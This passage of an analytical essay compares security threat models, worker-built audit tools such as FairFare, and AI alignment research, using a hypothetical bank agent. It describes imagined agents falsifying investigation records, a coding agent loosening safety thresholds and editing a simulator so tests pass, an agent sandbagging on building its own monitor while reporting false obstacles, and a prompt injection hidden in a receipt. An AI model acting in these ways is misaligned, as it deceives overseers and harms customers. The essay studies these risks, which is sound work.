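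### Drivers who measured the system

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from drivers who collected their own data instead of altering the platform's. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to build a tool that measures the "take rate", the share of a passenger's fare that the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips.

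The union had supported a 2023 transparency bill that failed. Some organisers blamed the platforms' lobbyists, who could quote internal figures that nobody else had. FairFare gave the union its own figures, which organisers say influenced both the wording and the passage of Colorado Senate Bill 24-75. The law requires platforms to disclose more about how they operate. Nobody can tell whether it would have passed without those figures. Kulynych and colleagues count laws and markets among a system's inputs, so FairFare is also a POT by their definition.

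FairFare needed only 45 participants, while a group that wants to retrain a platform's model may need 1 percent of the platform's users. A platform also cannot undo a law by changing its algorithm, though it may fail to comply. Calacci and colleagues describe a London organisation, Worker Info Exchange, that tried to collect drivers' data through access requests under European law. The platforms did not comply, and the drivers had no effective legal remedy.

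*FareShare* (2025) applies the same approach to deactivation, in which a platform suddenly closes a driver's account. The tool helps organisers estimate the driver's lost wages. The study cites research from Washington State in which platforms overturned 80 percent of appealed deactivations. Drivers with a strong case are probably the most likely to appeal, so the overall share of wrong deactivations may be lower.

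## Security threat models and alignment research compared

The Colorado drivers were up against companies whose software did what the companies wanted, whereas alignment research is mostly about software that does something its own developers did not want. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out an early agenda for alignment research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using a cleaning robot as their main example. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way because the reward doesn't account for the vase, which the researchers call a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own camera, which they call reward hacking. Nobody attacks the robot in either case, and the researchers leave such attacks to security research.

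Parallels between this agenda and the lab's work are a matter of interpretation, and Troncoso and her colleagues do not argue for them in the papers on evasion, synthetic data or POTs.

### One bank, three sources of harm

Suppose a bank hands complaints about blocked payments to an agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write. The agent reads customers' messages and attachments, releases payments and closes cases. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an attached receipt to make the agent release a stolen payment, an attack called prompt injection. The bank itself could set the agent up to save money by not investigating small payments, since investigating a $40 payment may cost more than $40. Honest customers would then never get those payments released. Or the agent could learn behavior that neither the bank nor its supplier intended. If training rewarded it for every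 closed case, it might close the hard ones without looking into them and record investigations that never happened.

SPRING's evasion work is about people like the fraudster, and its POT work is about companies like this bank, while alignment researchers worry about the agent. They often speak of a model's goals or aims, which can simply mean an outcome that its behaviour reliably brings about.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, sorted these risks by what goes wrong: the model pursues the wrong goal, makes a mistake, or follows a harmful instruction. The document put prompt injection under wrong goals, along with a model deleting all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI revised it in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that the new one sorts risks by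 where they start: manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers.

The new list separates the fraudster from the agent, as a threat model would. Mowshowitz objects that mistakes and wrong goals now share a category. The bank would care about the difference because it can catch an agent's honest mistakes by reading its records, but that doesn't work if the agent falsifies them.

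### Whom each approach trusts

In the analysis of the fraud detector, the bank, its staff and its computers were trusted, and whoever submitted the payment was not. OpenAI's document ranks sources of instructions in a similar way. In the 2025 version, the company's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and weak defaults. Quoted text, attachments and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. In this example, the bank is the developer and the customer is the user, so a model that follows the ranking ignores the instruction in the receipt.

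The same ranking puts the bank above the customer it is failing. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to be less competitive. Kulynych and his co-authors assume instead that a provider may profit from the harm. Competition protects customers who can easily change banks, but not people who aren't customers, such as the residents of a street that a navigation app fills with traffic. These people also have no place in the ranking, though the fixed rules give them some protection, including a ban on directly causing physical harm.

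Side effects raise the same difficulty. In the 2026 revision, OpenAI changed the control of side effects from a fixed rule to a default that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already do. But a side effect can harm someone other than the user who overrode the default, in which case it is an externality.

A ranking of instructions also works only if the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. Under the 2026 version, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any evidence of their own misalignment. Training for this is sensible, but a security analyst would not rely on it, because a misaligned model might not comply.

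### Failure, evidence and repair

For a security researcher, the bank's system fails if the fraudster can profitably get a payment released. For the POT researchers, the system can fail people even when it works as the bank designed it. An alignment researcher would call the invented investigation a failure even if every affected customer would have lost the case anyway, because the bank no longer knows what its agent does.

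The cost-cutting agent is harder to classify, since it does what the bank intends. Alignment can mean following the intentions of developers, users or society, and these conflict here. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October revision, which relies more on the models' judgment where instructions don't cover a case, while keeping them faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent built this way might warn the bank that its policy is unfair to customers, but it would probably still carry the policy out unless the policy broke a law or another fixed rule.

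Evidence is easier to get in the fraud case. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, and the detector gives a payment the same score in a laboratory as in the bank. The agent is itself the possible source of harm, and it may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz quotes a new fixed rule that OpenAI's models should treat side effects as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation. Models that obey the rule would be easier to test, but a test alone cannot show whether a model obeys it when nobody is testing.

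The bank is expected to repair its own fraud detector, while POTs give tools to the people affected. Alignment research mostly relies on the developer, who can retrain the model, to fix problems. Overdorf and colleagues criticised fairness research for relying on the provider in this way, and their criticism applies in part to alignment research. A supplier has a strong motive to fix an agent that deceives the bank, because the bank is paying for it, but much less reason to fix one that serves the bank well at its customers' expense.

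### Two theories of a wrong goal

Kulynych and colleagues model a company that maximises its own version of social benefit, B̂, instead of the true benefit, B. Replacing the company with an AI system and B̂ with the system's training objective gives the standard alignment problem, in which a capable optimiser has an objective that differs from what people want. However, the company chooses an objective whose errors harm outsiders, whereas in most alignment models the harm falls on the person who chose the objective.

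The theories also differ on how much harm a wrong objective does. In the POT analysis, a small error does hardly any harm, because the loss grows with the square of the error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising an objective that leaves out even one thing people value eventually makes outcomes worse without limit.

One of their examples is a service that recommends videos or posts. People value four things about it: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety, and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and because attention is limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, so the system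 maximises those. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the first two, the values reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. A trial that stopped there would have looked like a clear success. But the system continues, because revenue and engagement can still rise, and it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

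The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. To see how it can grow without limit, suppose the bank's agent divides a fixed amount of working time between speed (a) and care (b), both measured from today's level, so that a + b cannot exceed zero. Let the true value be

U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b),

which means that each matters more the less there is of it. Today a and b are both zero, and U is −2, its highest possible value. The bank rewards speed alone. If the agent moves t units from care to speed, the loss is

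e^t + e^(−t) − 2.

For t = 0.1 this is 0.01, almost exactly t², the same small loss as in the POT analysis. For t = 3 it is about 18, and for t = 5 about 146. The two theories therefore agree about small errors. They differ because the company's version of social benefit peaks close to the true peak, and the company stops there, while a score that counts only speed has no peak.

| | Kulynych and colleagues | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
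|---|---|---|
| The error | The provider's version of social benefit differs slightly from the true one | The objective omits at least one thing people value |
| Shape of the functions | Smooth, each with a single peak | More of each valued thing is always better, but resources are limited |
| How far optimisation goes | Close to the peak of the provider's own version | As far as the objective can rise |
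| Further condition | The provider shifts only a small weight towards the true benefit | Going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, and something omitted can fall very low |
| Result | Harm grows with the square of the error | Harm can exceed any level |

The last condition on the right matters a lot. If a regulation kept the agent's care from falling more than 0.5 below today's level, the loss could never exceed about 0.26. Setting a minimum level for the things the objective leaves out therefore protects against large losses, but someone has to know what those things are.

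Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to keep everything its objective omits at its starting level, so that every gain in its score is a real gain, though they concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of things. The second is to let a person update the objective regularly or switch the system off. If the system might sacrifice a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the system wastes nothing, the person can always choose the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Improvement is then guaranteed as long as those priorities differ enough and the system changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

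Both remedies assume that the people who notice the harm control the objective. The bank can rewrite its agent's objective, but its blocked customers can't, and the residents of Leonia can't rewrite Waze's. POTs are for people like these customers and residents.

### Harm that comes from competence

A newer result gives more reason for pessimism about getting the objective right. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursued a random objective would rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

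They then ask how much the designer has to tell the system about what people want for it to stay above the threshold. Their answer is a lower bound on the number of bits,

information ≥ D / p,

where p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as the value of pursuing a random objective falls towards zero. The designer has to divide by p because a list with one safe outcome is no use if that outcome turns out to be unreachable. The system needs a long list of alternatives.

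The answer depends entirely on these two numbers. If the threshold is 0.5 and a random objective yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of what happens afterwards. They think one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

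The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption, because a system that has learned that one blackout is bad can presumably guess that the next would be bad too. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes together, but it still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay very large for their coding agent, and leave a fuller treatment to later work.

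Their example is more persuasive than the bound. In it, a power company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can ban both tricks once it knows about them, but it cannot list every trick beforehand.

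They analyse limiting capability as a fix. They prove that for any amount of information there is some objective, and some limit on how hard the system optimises it, that together do better than an uninformed system. The proof doesn't show how to find this combination. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version or stopping its training early.

OpenAI's document could avoid part of the problem because, according to Mowshowitz, it still consists of principles and rules of action. Such rules apply to what a model does along the way, while the theorems cover only objectives that score the result. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. A model's written rules are also separate from the reward that shaped it, so the agent that learned to close cases unread may have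 had good written rules.

### Whether safety claims need an attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for security's standards. They found that papers on defences against adversarial examples had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security problem, and had not fully described what attackers could and could not do. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a defence against invisible changes to the sign's image doesn't prevent that. The criticism applies equally to a company that calls its model safe, which should have to state which harm it has ruled out, from whom, and within what limits.

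*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither safety nor security research is enough alone. Safety research developed around unintended harm and security research around deliberate attacks, and the two fields use the same terms differently. The paper's main evidence is that people can get language models to produce content that safety training taught them to refuse, because the training wasn't designed to withstand an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) likewise describes how safety failures can cause security failures and vice versa. This is the easiest of the positions to accept, but it doesn't settle which methods to use when there is no attacker.

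*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that it is a mistake to look for safety in the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. The paper therefore places most safeguards outside the model, such as in the filters that scan incoming mail. OpenAI partly agrees, and wrote in 2025 that changing model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk. In the bank, requiring a person to approve every release above $500 would limit the damage from a hidden instruction, whichever model the bank used.

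Alignment researchers can reply that all this assumes a person outside the system who has a purpose. The core concern Marklund and colleagues describe is that people might unintentionally build an AI system that pursues goals at odds with theirs. The lab's evasion method depends on prices and gains, but the agent that invents investigations has no costs or gains that an analyst could put in dollars, so the formula for attack utility has no inputs. Improving the system's surroundings may not be enough either, if the system is capable enough to get around them.

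That reply is right about motives, but a threat model also covers what the adversary knows and can do, and the bank can specify both for its agent. The bank knows which records the agent can read or alter and how much money the agent can release. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *AI Control*. They make the worst-case assumption that a model is trying to get past its safeguards, and have one team play the model while another designs the safeguards. It then matters much less whether the model really has that aim.

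Worst-case reasoning also applies when there is no attacker. Just as a fraudster finds the rare payment that a detector misses, an optimiser that searches through thousands of strategies will find the rare one that its objective scores too highly. High average accuracy or a mostly correct objective therefore gives little assurance against this kind of search.

### Cases that fit the attacker model

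Troncoso co-authored *Neural Exec* (2024), a paper on prompt injection. Prompt injection fits an ordinary threat model because an outside attacker has a goal, controls some of the text the model reads, and can try again after a failed attempt.

Kireev and Troncoso also helped study whether developers can prevent image generators from producing child sexual abuse imagery by filtering the training data. According to CISPA, a German research centre for information security, the team defined what a secure filter must achieve and found that current filters offer limited protection for models that companies keep private and none for models whose weights are public.

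The adversary in that study is a person who wants to misuse the model. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, since the protection depends on how the company releases the model. Their argument has a limit, though, because this imagery is harmful in any setting, unlike a persuasive email, whose harm depends on its use. It therefore makes sense to ask what the model itself can produce.

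### A case without an attacker

Now suppose the bank asks its agent to help write the software that will monitor it. The agent discards working solutions, reports obstacles that do not exist, and does not disclose that it is doing less than it could. It still does similar coding tasks for other parts of the bank as well as ever. If the agent had openly refused, the bank would at least have known it was not getting the agent's help.

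In this case no outsider has tricked the agent, and no one profits. Narayanan and Kapoor's position also fits poorly, since another model given the same tasks in the same bank might do them honestly. How much harm the agent does still depends on its surroundings, especially on whether the bank relies on the agent's work without checking it.

Some of the lab's methods would still be useful. The bank could look for a gap by giving the agent matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, much as Stadler and her co-authors trained generators with and without one patient's record. The lab's work on unequal leakage also gives a reason not to rely on the average gap. A model that did slightly worse on everything would be a nuisance, but its average gap could be as large as, or larger than, that of a model that failed only on the few tasks that mattered most.

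The bank could also hold its supplier to a security standard of evidence. If the supplier says the agent is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal of its own because no test found one, that result is weak evidence unless the tests would have detected such a goal. The same is true of a privacy attack that finds no leak. The supplier could check its tests by deliberately training a copy of the agent to misbehave and seeing whether they catch it. Even then, an agent that learned to misbehave by accident might misbehave differently from the copy.

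The supplier might instead argue that the agent is not capable enough to do serious damage, whatever its goals. This resembles arguing that a detector is safe because no thief can afford to evade it, which holds only until evasion becomes cheaper. The supplier would have to make its case again for each more capable model.
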